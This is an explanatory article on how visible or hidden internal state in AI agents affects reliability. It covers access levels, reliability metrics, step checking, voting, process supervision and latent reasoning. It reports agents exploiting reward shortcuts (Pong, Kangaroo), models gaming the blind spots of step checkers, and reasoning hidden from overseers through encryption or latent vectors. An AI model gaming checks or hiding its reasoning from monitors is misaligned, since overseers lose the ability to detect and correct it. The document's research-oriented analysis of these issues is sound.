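# Visible and hidden reasoning in AI agents, and how access to internal state affects reliability

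## What an agent's internal state is and what it means to see it

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and reading the result. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The action is often a tool call, which is a structured request to search a database, run a program or send a payment. An agent's internal state is everything between its input and its action, including its reasoning, plans and memory, the messages between its components, and the numerical activity of the network. Some designs let people inspect much of this state, while others hold it in a form nobody can read or keep it from the people who rely on the result. Whether this difference affects reliability is hard to discuss because researchers use each of the terms "transparent", "white-box"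 and "reliable" in more than one sense.

### The agent loop

For example, an agent might check and pay supplier invoices for a manufacturing company. When a parts supplier emails an invoice for 4,200 euros, the agent has to compare it with the purchase order and delivery record, confirm that the bank account matches the one on file, and then either pay the invoice or refer it to a clerk.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by an OpenAI engineer (Bolin, 2026), describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. Ordinary software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a tool call or a closing message. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message. An invoice agent could run the same way.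 It might make five calls (read the invoice, fetch the order, fetch the delivery record, look up the bank details, pay) and then report that the payment has gone out. Codex sends the whole history with every query, so the prompt grows at each step and is the model's only record of earlier steps.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the loop as a short set of equations. At step t the agent takes an observation o and retrieves relevant memory m. The model, written as a policy π, then proposes a candidate action a:

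a ~ π( · | o, m)

A validator checks the candidate action before it is executed, and executing the approved action changes both the outside world and the memory for step t + 1. Xu counts payments among the high-risk, irreversible actions that should trigger extra verification or human confirmation. Looking up a purchase order can go through with little checking. Someone could write the observation, the memory and the candidate to a file. The step from these values to the action is represented by the single symbol π, which stands for billions of arithmetic operations.

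### Where the state lives

*Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), lists seven things that shape an agent's behaviour and that someone may need to see: its goal, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies, and outcomes. For the invoice agent, a belief might be that the supplier changed banks in March, and a policy might be that a clerk approves anything above 5,000 euros. The list sorts state by content, but visibility also depends on where that content is stored, because the same belief can be a line in a database or a pattern in the network that no one has located.

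Some agents record the plan separately from the reasoning. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool for updating its task plan, so each revision appears as an item in the record. In other agents, the plan exists only as part of the reasoning. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model produces before it answers or acts, such as "the account number differs from the one on file, but the supplier announced a new bank". Tool calls and their results are usually the easiest part to read, since each has a name, arguments and an output.

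Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, separates an agent's working memory, the scratchpad for the current case, from long-term stores of past case records and reference documents. He recommends a gate between the two, so that a guess made while handling one invoice is not stored as a fact about the supplier.

Once the company splits the job between agents, such as one that checks invoices and one that pays them, the agents have to send each other messages. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) describes how such agents pass plans, intermediate reasoning or tool outputs to one another, and how small errors spread from agent to agent. If the paying agent receives the words "bank details verified", it may be unable to find out that the checking agent compared only the supplier's name.

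The lowest level of an agent's internal state is its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Every written item affects the model's next action only through them. Some newer designs also do part of their reasoning in the activations without writing it as text, which is called latent reasoning.

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results, and it is never complete. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out that a model's activations, its cache of intermediate computations and even the full prompt at the moment of a decision exist only briefly, and that operators rarely save them. An auditor who investigates an agent's payment months later may find little more than the tool calls.

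### Unreadable state and withheld state

An agent's internal state can be inaccessible to a reader for two reasons. It may be in a form the reader can't understand. A bookkeeper who printed out every activation behind the 4,200-euro payment, for example, would have pages of decimals and no explanation. Or it may be readable, but someone withholds it.

This distinction is older than AI agents. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine learning in astronomy, attributes a version of it to Rudin, who in 2019 separated models that are too complex for anyone to understand from models that are closed only to people without proprietary access. One example is the software that courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, which is secret, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Burrell's 2016 account also lists technical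 illiteracy as a source of opacity. This applies to agents too, because a complete log of tool calls is of little use to a clerk who cannot read the format.

Making unreadable state readable requires a research advance, such as a method for translating activations into words, or a different design, while withheld state requires a decision by whoever holds it. The two can still look identical from the outside. Bolin shows that Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block, which the developer's machine stores and returns but cannot open. Codex now also encrypts the instructions a main agent gives its subagents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. When a conversation grows too long, the system replaces the history with a shorter list, including another encrypted item that "preserves the model's latent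 understanding of the original conversation". A developer cannot tell whether decrypting that item would yield sentences or numbers.

One party may be able to inspect an agent's internal state while another party investigating the same agent cannot. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case similar to that of the invoice agent. A financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has logs, prompts and tool-call traces and can replay parts of the episode, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to build a substitute model and draw conclusions from that, with much less confidence.

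### Levels of access

Four levels of access are enough for most comparisons. Suppose that the invoice agent has sent the money to the wrong account.

| Level | What the reader has | What the reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The closing message and the ledger entry | 4,200 euros went to an account that is not the supplier's |
| Actions | Tool calls, their arguments and their results | The agent never looked up the bank details on file |
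| Written reasoning | The plan and the chain of thought | The agent wrote that an email had already confirmed the new account |
| Activations | The network's internal numbers, plus tools for interpreting them | Possibly, whether the network registered the email as suspicious |

The levels usually build on each other, but access can have gaps in practice. For example, a company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can record every activation, but may not have kept the logs of the run that went wrong. The written reasoning available at the third level also may not reflect what caused the payment, which would limit what a reader can learn from it.

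Papers label these levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define the terms differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "black-box" for an evaluator who can query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Their grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as hidden activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Their white-box access means full activations, gradients (which show how small changes to the internals would alter the output) and permission to retrain the model. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026), a paper on tool calls by small models, also classes token probabilities as grey-box but classes all activations as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists chain of thought and the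 raw scores behind those probabilities alongside black-box access, at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme, a grey-box investigator has logs and tool-call traces but sees nothing inside the model. A claim such as "white-box access improved detection" therefore means little without the definition of white-box access being used.

These schemes all describe what an outsider may look at, but engineers also use "white-box" for systems built so that people can follow how they work. A system can be white-box in one sense and not the other. Someone who downloads the weights of an open model (the learned numbers that define it) has white-box access in the fullest sense, but may still have no idea why the model paid an invoice. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) argues that transparency means an understandable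 account of how input led to output, which publishing a model's parameters does not supply. Conversely, an agent built on a closed commercial model can still send every payment through a series of written checks that a bookkeeper could follow.

Below, "white-box" and "black-box" describe an agent's design. A white-box, or transparent, design lets people or programs inspect the agent's intermediate state in a form they can read. In a black-box, or opaque, design, that state is unreadable or is withheld from the person who needs it. These terms do not cover access to weights or activations, which is named separately.

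### What counts as reliable

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition does not apply to agents as it stands. It requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents have none of these yet. For example, it is unclear whether the invoice agent failed if it paid the right supplier the right amount but skipped the bank check.

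Nowaczyk defines reliability more broadly as "the consistent achievement of intended outcomes under stated conditions", within acceptable limits on safety, security, data protection and resource use, and with evidence that failure modes are "known, contained, and recoverable". A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues turn much of this into twelve measurements, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

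Consistency measures whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. If p is the share of repeated runs that succeed on a task, that task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. An invoice task scores 0.04 if the agent handles it correctly in three runs out of five, and 1 if the agent gets it wrong in all five, because the score measures only how steady the results are. Other metrics measure accuracy. Further metrics compare the agent's actions and their cost from run to run.

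Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The changes include failing tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so an agent that reports 95% confidence in a payment it got wrong receives a heavy penalty. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows. The paper leaves safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

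The team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period while overall reliability improved only a little, which shows that a more capable agent is not necessarily a more reliable one. Models handled broken tools well but reworded instructions much less consistently. Across runs, they tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in varying order. The team used only two benchmarks with one software set-up each, so the gap between accuracy and reliability gains could differ elsewhere.

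These measurements leave out recoverability. Rabanser and colleagues set aside maintainability, which covers repair time and ease of modification, as a property of the infrastructure around the agent. Their research agenda does include returning an agent to an earlier state after an error, which is hard because a usable checkpoint has to capture inferred context and plans as well as data. For the invoice agent, recovery is a large part of the job, since someone has to get the money back and prevent the same error with next month's invoice. A working definition of reliability therefore has four parts: consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure, and recoverability. The severity of failures should be recorded separately.

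### Two questions about visibility

Visibility may change how often an agent fails, and it may also change how people find, explain and repair the failures. People who argue for transparent agents often conflate these two effects, but evidence about one does not settle the other.

An agent's failure rate can be measured without seeing its internal state. Most of the metrics above need only outcomes, actions and a confidence rating, and none needs activations, so an agent whose internals are entirely hidden could score very well. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) attaches a statistical guarantee to an agent's accuracy without access to its internals. The guarantee holds on average for questions like those used to calibrate it, so it doesn't establish that the agent handled a particular invoice correctly, and it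 weakens when the questions change. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses a philosophical version of this position, that we can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works.

Measuring an agent from the outside misses some failures. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for lawyers, argues that tests of outputs can confirm only the failures that show up in outputs, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true one. The skipped bank check is a failure that such tests can miss. As long as every invoice is genuine, the agent's record shows no errors, but the first forged invoice will go through. Seeing an agent's internal state can therefore raise its *measured* failure rate even when its behaviour has not changed, which can mislead anyone comparing an open design with a closed one.

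Finding a failure does not necessarily provide the information needed to repair it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, gives the example of a test that finds a prompt able to defeat a model's safeguard. The test does not show why the safeguard failed, which component was responsible or how to improve the system. Consistent failures can also make repair possible, even without access to internal state. Rabanser and colleagues compare two models with equal accuracy, one of which fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks while the other fails on a different set each time. Engineers can debug the consistent model from outside. If the invoice agent always fails on credit notes, the company can send them to a clerk without examining the agent's reasoning.

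Suppose an opaque invoice agent mishandles one payment in a thousand and a transparent one mishandles one in two hundred. The opaque agent fails less often, but these rates don't show how long its errors stay hidden, or whether the same error will recur every month because no one can find the cause. The transparent agent's errors may come with a trace that shows a missing bank check, and an engineer who adds the check may bring its failure rate below the opaque agent's. But finding faults faster lowers the failure rate only if someone fixes them successfully. Making an agent write out its steps can also change what it does, which could directly raise or lower its failure rate.

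Counting errors is also harder when a clerk reads the agent's trace before a payment goes out. The clerk stops some bad payments, so the company loses less, but the agent proposes just as many bad payments as before. Researchers studying visibility therefore have to specify whether they are counting the errors the agent makes or the errors the reviewer misses.

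## Agents built from readable parts and checked step by step

Designers can make an agent's decisions understandable to people by basing every decision on named variables, such as "distance to the ball" or "account number matches". The agent's working state is then readable from the start, so nobody has to translate activations afterwards. Video games are convenient for testing this idea because researchers can change a game's rules and see how the score changes.

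### Named variables and the Pong shortcut

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games and called them SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that passes on only quantities people have defined, so everything after it has to work with those quantities. A SCoBot has two bottlenecks in a row:

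screen images → objects → relations → action

The agent first turns the last few screen images into a list of objects with properties such as type, position and size. It then applies a fixed set of functions to the list to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. An action selector uses these relations to choose a move. The researchers trained the selector as a small neural network by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the game's rewards), then converted it into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no comparisons. In Skiing, for instance, the tree steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. For comparison, the researchers also trained conventional "deep" agents, whose networks choose actions directly from pixels.

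In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the SCoBot's decision tree largely ignored the ball and compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's. The researchers then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The researchers think the opponent's paddle was the more dependable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

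To confirm this, the team made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. The researchers had seen no earlier sign of the problem in the deep agents. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have concluded that the agents were attending to the right things.

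The team repaired the flaw by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. SCoBots without access to that object could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. In ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SCoBots averaged 17.2 with the opponent on the list and 17.5 without it, while the deep agents averaged 16.4. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so neither the flaw nor the repair was detectable from the ordinary Pong scores.

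The transparent agent learned the same shortcut as the opaque ones and failed just as badly when the shortcut stopped working. But its design changed how people found the fault and made it easier to remove. Hiding the opponent would have exposed the fault in the deep agents too, but someone would have had to think of that test, and the idea came from the decision tree. The repair also depended on a person knowing that Pong can be played without watching the opponent.

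Delfosse and colleagues found a similar case in the game Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo but earns more points by punching monkeys on the ground floor. Agents learned to stay downstairs and punch. The named variables let the researchers add a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, and agents trained with it completed the level.

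These results assumed a nearly perfect list of objects, which the team read from the game's memory. When they dropped 5% of objects from the list and added about three pixels of noise to positions, object-based agents with a neural selector still learned to play comparably well in every game except Kangaroo. Richer environments pose a different difficulty, because someone has to decide which variables to define. For example, the SCoBots' variables cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

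### Later tests of the same shortcut

Some of the same researchers turned the modified Pong into a general test. *HackAtari* (2024) offered 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to more than 224 variations on 33 games. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that does worse on an easier game has probably learned the wrong thing. In an online study with about 130 people, average human performance clearly improved on 13 of 15 modified games.

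The deep agents mostly got worse. The table gives the Pong scores that Blüml and colleagues report for six of them, in the ordinary game and in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

| Deep agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than most of the others, kept most of its score without any readable variables, so they are not the only protection against this shortcut. But IMPALA was not robust in general. It lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study.

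SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the agents tested, at 20%. As expected, colour changes barely affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance badly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains why naming the objects is not enough. The opponent's height predicts the ball's height equally well whether the agent receives both as pixels or as labelled numbers, so nothing in training favours using the ball. The paper proposes working out which variables cause which, so that an agent can rely on the ball's own motion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that masking everything except the objects in the image also reduces the Pong shortcut, without a full list of named properties. Some of the benefit of an object-based design may therefore come from removing distracting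 input, which does not require the agent's decisions to be readable.

### A modular system that failed and could still be diagnosed

Readable intermediate state also helped investigators explain a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the car's decisions to a tenth of a second.

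The car's software worked in stages. It detected an object, labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and then planned the car's steering and braking. The system recorded the labels and predicted paths. Uber gave these records to the investigators and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. It treated her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane. With 1.2 seconds left, it predicted a bicycle directly in the car's path, but by then it was too late for the car to steer around her.

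The software was also designed to hold back braking for one second in an emergency while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

Because the stages were separate, the investigators could trace the failure to particular rules, and Uber could change them. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and brakes hard without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have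 prevented the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the car would handle other situations.

The software's records explained only part of what happened. They showed which labels the classifier chose, but not why it chose them. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, which removed an independent check on its own system.

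The operator had much less information than the investigators had later. The car did not alert her when the one-second delay began. Readable internal state helps people diagnose a failure afterward, but it can prevent one only if a person or program receives it in time to act.

### What a check at each step is worth

Any check strict enough to catch errors will also interrupt correct actions, and Uber's delay was an attempt to deal with this problem. Simple arithmetic shows how much a check helps and when it stops helping much.

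Suppose an agent has to complete a series of steps and every step must be right. Let e be the chance that a step is wrong, and let c be the share of wrong steps that a checker catches. When the checker catches an error, the agent tries the step again, and r is the chance that the second attempt is also wrong. Nobody checks the second attempt. A step can then end up wrong in two ways. The checker can miss the error, with probability e(1 − c), or it can catch the error and the retry can fail, with probability e × c × r. The error that remains is

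e(1 − c) + ecr

If steps fail independently, an agent's chance of completing n steps is (1 − p)^n, where p is its chance of getting each step wrong. The table applies this formula to a 20-step job with a p of 2%.

| Checking | Remaining error per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| Catches 80%, retries fail 2% of the time | 0.43% | 92% |
| Catches 80%, retries fail half the time | 1.2% | 79% |
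| Catches every error, retries fail half the time | 1% | 82% |

The value of r matters as much as the checker's quality. A perfect checker paired with an agent that tends to repeat its mistakes does worse than an 80% checker paired with an agent whose second attempt is as good as a fresh one. If an invoice agent misreads a blurred account number, it may well misread it again, in which case a clean copy of the invoice would help more than a stricter checker.

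With the same numbers, checking each readable step raises success more than checking only the final result. A checker that sees only the outcome, catches 80% of failed runs and orders one complete rerun raises success from 67% to about 85%, compared with 92% for step checks with fresh retries. The reruns add more than five steps per job on average, while the step-level retries add about a third of a step. A whole job also can't be rerun if one of its steps has already sent a payment. Step checking does, however, take 20 checks instead of one.

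A checker can also raise false alarms. Suppose it flags 5% of correct steps, and a retry of such a step goes wrong 2% of the time. The chance of a fully correct job falls only from 92% to 90%, but about three quarters of all retries are now unnecessary, and roughly 63% of jobs contain at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable if the retry is another call to a model. If each alarm goes to a clerk, most jobs will interrupt the clerk needlessly, and the clerk may start approving flagged steps without reading them.

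This model is optimistic in assuming that every error sits in a step the checker can look at. If an invoice agent skips the bank check, each step it did take may still be correct. Catching the omission requires a rule about the whole sequence, such as "no payment without a bank check".

### A million steps without an error

An agent that errs once in a thousand steps has essentially no chance of completing a million steps unaided. But in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a task of that length using a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini.

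The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. The team gave each move to a separate model call. Each call received only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, whereas in Codex each call receives the full history. Each call returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.

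For every step, the system sampled answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other answer. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of finishing the puzzle is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With one error per thousand answers, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical at this length. The team used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

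Voting helps only if the model does not keep making the same mistake, which r accounts for in the formula for step checks. The system therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that they were signs of faulty reasoning. The filter barely changed the average error rate but had more effect on steps where the first two answers were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the software accepted long answers and repaired their formatting. Even with the filter, one step took 18 rounds of voting. The cost of the run is inversely proportional to the share of answers that survive, so a filter that rejects one answer in twenty adds about 5%.

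The system exposed the position of the disks after each move. The voting software compared only the answers, not the reasoning behind them, so the same method could work with a model whose reasoning is hidden, as long as the model reports its state often enough. If the model erred on one move in a hundred and the system compared answers only after every thousand moves, two samples would almost never agree on the entire sequence. The run would then cost well over ten thousand times as much as one with a comparison after every move, according to the cost model in Meyerson and colleagues.

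The researchers also divided the task into steps in advance and included a strategy in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. With that rule, each step has exactly one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and explain that they wanted to test execution separately from planning. Voting does not protect against a bad plan. If an invoice agent's instructions require it to compare supplier names but omit account numbers, every call will approve a forged invoice with the right supplier name, no matter how many calls vote.

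In a smaller experiment, the team let the model break up multiplication problems itself and vote on how to do so. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a first sign that the method can work without a ready-made plan, although multiplication is another task in which every step has a definite right answer.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

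Developers can also use step checks to train a model. In outcome supervision, the model learns from whether its final answer is right, while in process supervision it learns from a judgement on each step. Process supervision therefore does not give full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out.

The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues, which used mathematics problems. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and used them to train reward models, which score solutions. They compared three kinds of labels on the same solutions. A larger reward model produced two of them, one judging every step and the other judging the solution as a whole. The third came from checking the final answer. Reward models trained on step labels did significantly better at every quantity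 of data. The size of their advantage over final-answer checking may be specific to this dataset, where, as Lightman and colleagues note, wrong reasoning reaches the right answer unusually often.

Later papers still use step-by-step checking but report weaknesses in the checkers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive, and instead trains a checker only on whether its verdict about the whole solution is correct. The checker's judgements of individual steps also improve, so supervising outcomes and supervising steps are less opposed than they first appeared. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-level reward models usually fail to generalise to harder mathematics and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise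 each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, also cites two benchmarks that show the limits of learned step checkers.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model optimised directly on a step checker's scores can learn to exploit the checker's blind spots without reasoning any better. In the formula above, c falls when the problems get harder, and it falls further once the agent has learned which errors the checker misses.

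*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a learned step checker is itself opaque and open to gaming. It replaces the learned checker with programmed checks on the type of data each operation should return. These checks need no step labels, and they check structure exhaustively. For an invoice agent, such a check could guarantee that the account number has a valid format, but not that it belongs to the supplier. The paper also notes that an agent's individual actions are harder to judge than steps in a proof, because often only the eventual outcome shows whether an action was right.

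### Whether readable designs cost accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Rudin argued that decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare should be made with interpretable models rather than black boxes that are explained afterward. A common objection is that readable models make more errors. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model, in some cases because they assume it would be less accurate.

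*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), also co-written by Rudin, goes furthest. It argues that nobody has shown readable models to be less accurate in general, once the comparison covers all the work of developing a model. People who can read a model notice faulty data and wrong assumptions, and fixing them makes the model more accurate. The paper acknowledges that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be very small.

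That concession covers much of the opposing view. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as real. It notes that interpretability in linear models often means using only a few variables, and that practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the trade-off depends on what "interpretable" means. Making a model small enough to take in at a glance usually reduces its accuracy. If a person only needs to follow each decision through meaningful variables, how much accuracy is lost depends on whether someone can find the right variables.

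Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots, which are readable game-playing agents, did at least about as well as deep agents on all nine games, but both had only a short training run of 20 million frames. In Kangaroo, the SCoBots with human guidance scored 4,050 and the deep agents scored 790. The same team's deep agents scored about 13,300 on an older version of the game environment with different settings, and Blüml and colleagues got about 13,500 from a deep agent of the same family after 200 million frames. Given these higher scores, the original comparison is not evidence that readable agents can match the best deep ones. The higher scores do not show that the deep agents played as intended, however, since Kangaroo awards points for punching monkeys.

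Choosing the wrong variables can substantially lower an agent's score. In Boxing, SCoBots averaged 97.1 with the full set of variables and 69.0 after the researchers pruned the ones they considered unimportant. Removing the relations between objects hurt the decision-tree agents in six of nine games but hurt agents with a neural selector in only one, because a neural network, unlike a tree, can recompute a missing relation.

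The measured benefit of readability also depends on the test. A comparison limited to ordinary Pong would show none, because the repair mattered only when the opponent was hidden. The result supports Rudin's argument about the development process, but only where someone reads the model and acts on what they find.

Her argument mostly concerns models that make one kind of prediction from a known set of inputs. An agent that reads emails and writes code has no such set, and a decision tree could not replace its language model. Designers of such agents could compromise, as in the Towers of Hanoi system, by leaving the language model unreadable but making the state between its calls explicit enough to check. They can check less of the work this way when the model does more within a single call.

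## Reasoning written as text and reasoning carried in hidden states

A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning in a single call, or none. How much of its work appears as text depends partly on how it carries intermediate results from one step to the next. A model using an explicit chain of thought writes them down, while one using latent reasoning passes them on as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A looped model still writes text but does more computation before each token.

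### Writing the steps down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input into a vector and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using information from that token and the ones before it. The top layer's output vector for the latest token is called the last hidden state. The model turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Each run is called a forward pass.

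With a chain of thought, the model produces its intermediate steps this way as well as its answer. For a prompt x, a chain of thought c and an answer y, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give the probability as

p(c, y | x) = ∏ p(cₜ | x, c₁ … cₜ₋₁) × ∏ p(yₘ | x, c, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The first product covers the reasoning tokens and the second covers the answer tokens. Each token depends on every token before it, so once a model has written "1200" it can use that number later without recalculating it, even if the number is wrong.

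After each step, the model passes only the chosen token back to its first layer. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A last hidden state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 33,000 bits, although a model may not use all of that capacity.

### Feeding the hidden state back in

Latent reasoning skips the choice of a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), which uses the last hidden state directly as the next input. If latent reasoning starts after token i, the model's input at a later position t is

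e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

where e(x) is the ordinary vector for token x and each h is a last hidden state. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the software inserts an end marker and the model goes back to writing text.

Training a model to reason in vectors is hard because nobody knows what the right vectors look like, so developers can't show it good examples as they can with written steps. Coconut therefore starts from written reasoning and removes it in stages. The model first learns from complete worked solutions. At stage k, the researchers replace the first k written steps with continuous thoughts and score the model only on the remaining text. The vectors don't have to encode the deleted steps, as long as they help the model predict that text.

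Hao and colleagues tested this on GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths word problems, using the small 2019 model GPT-2. Coconut solved 34.1% of the problems, compared with 42.9% for a written chain of thought and 16.5% for a model trained to answer immediately. When the team skipped the training stages and trained the model on questions and answers alone, it solved 14.4%.

Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, and used about 14 tokens per problem instead of 49. Hao and colleagues designed this logic test so that models have to search through branching chains of facts. They think Coconut did better because a vector can hold several candidate steps at once. In one problem, the model first gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch, but after a second continuous thought it gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch. However, a model given the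 same staged training without continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of the gain probably came from the training schedule. The vectors made a clear difference on GSM8k, where leaving them out cut accuracy to 21.6%.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages. In their method, one model learns two tasks together. As a "teacher" it writes out the solution, and as a "student" it produces six continuous thoughts followed by the answer. The training loss, which measures how far the model is from what the researchers want, has three parts:

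loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × alignment loss

The teacher and student losses penalise wrong text. The alignment loss compares the model's activations in the two tasks at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", and pushes the student's activations towards the teacher's. The colon comes just before the answer, so the teacher's activations there reflect the whole written solution. Without the alignment loss, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7% to 24.5%.

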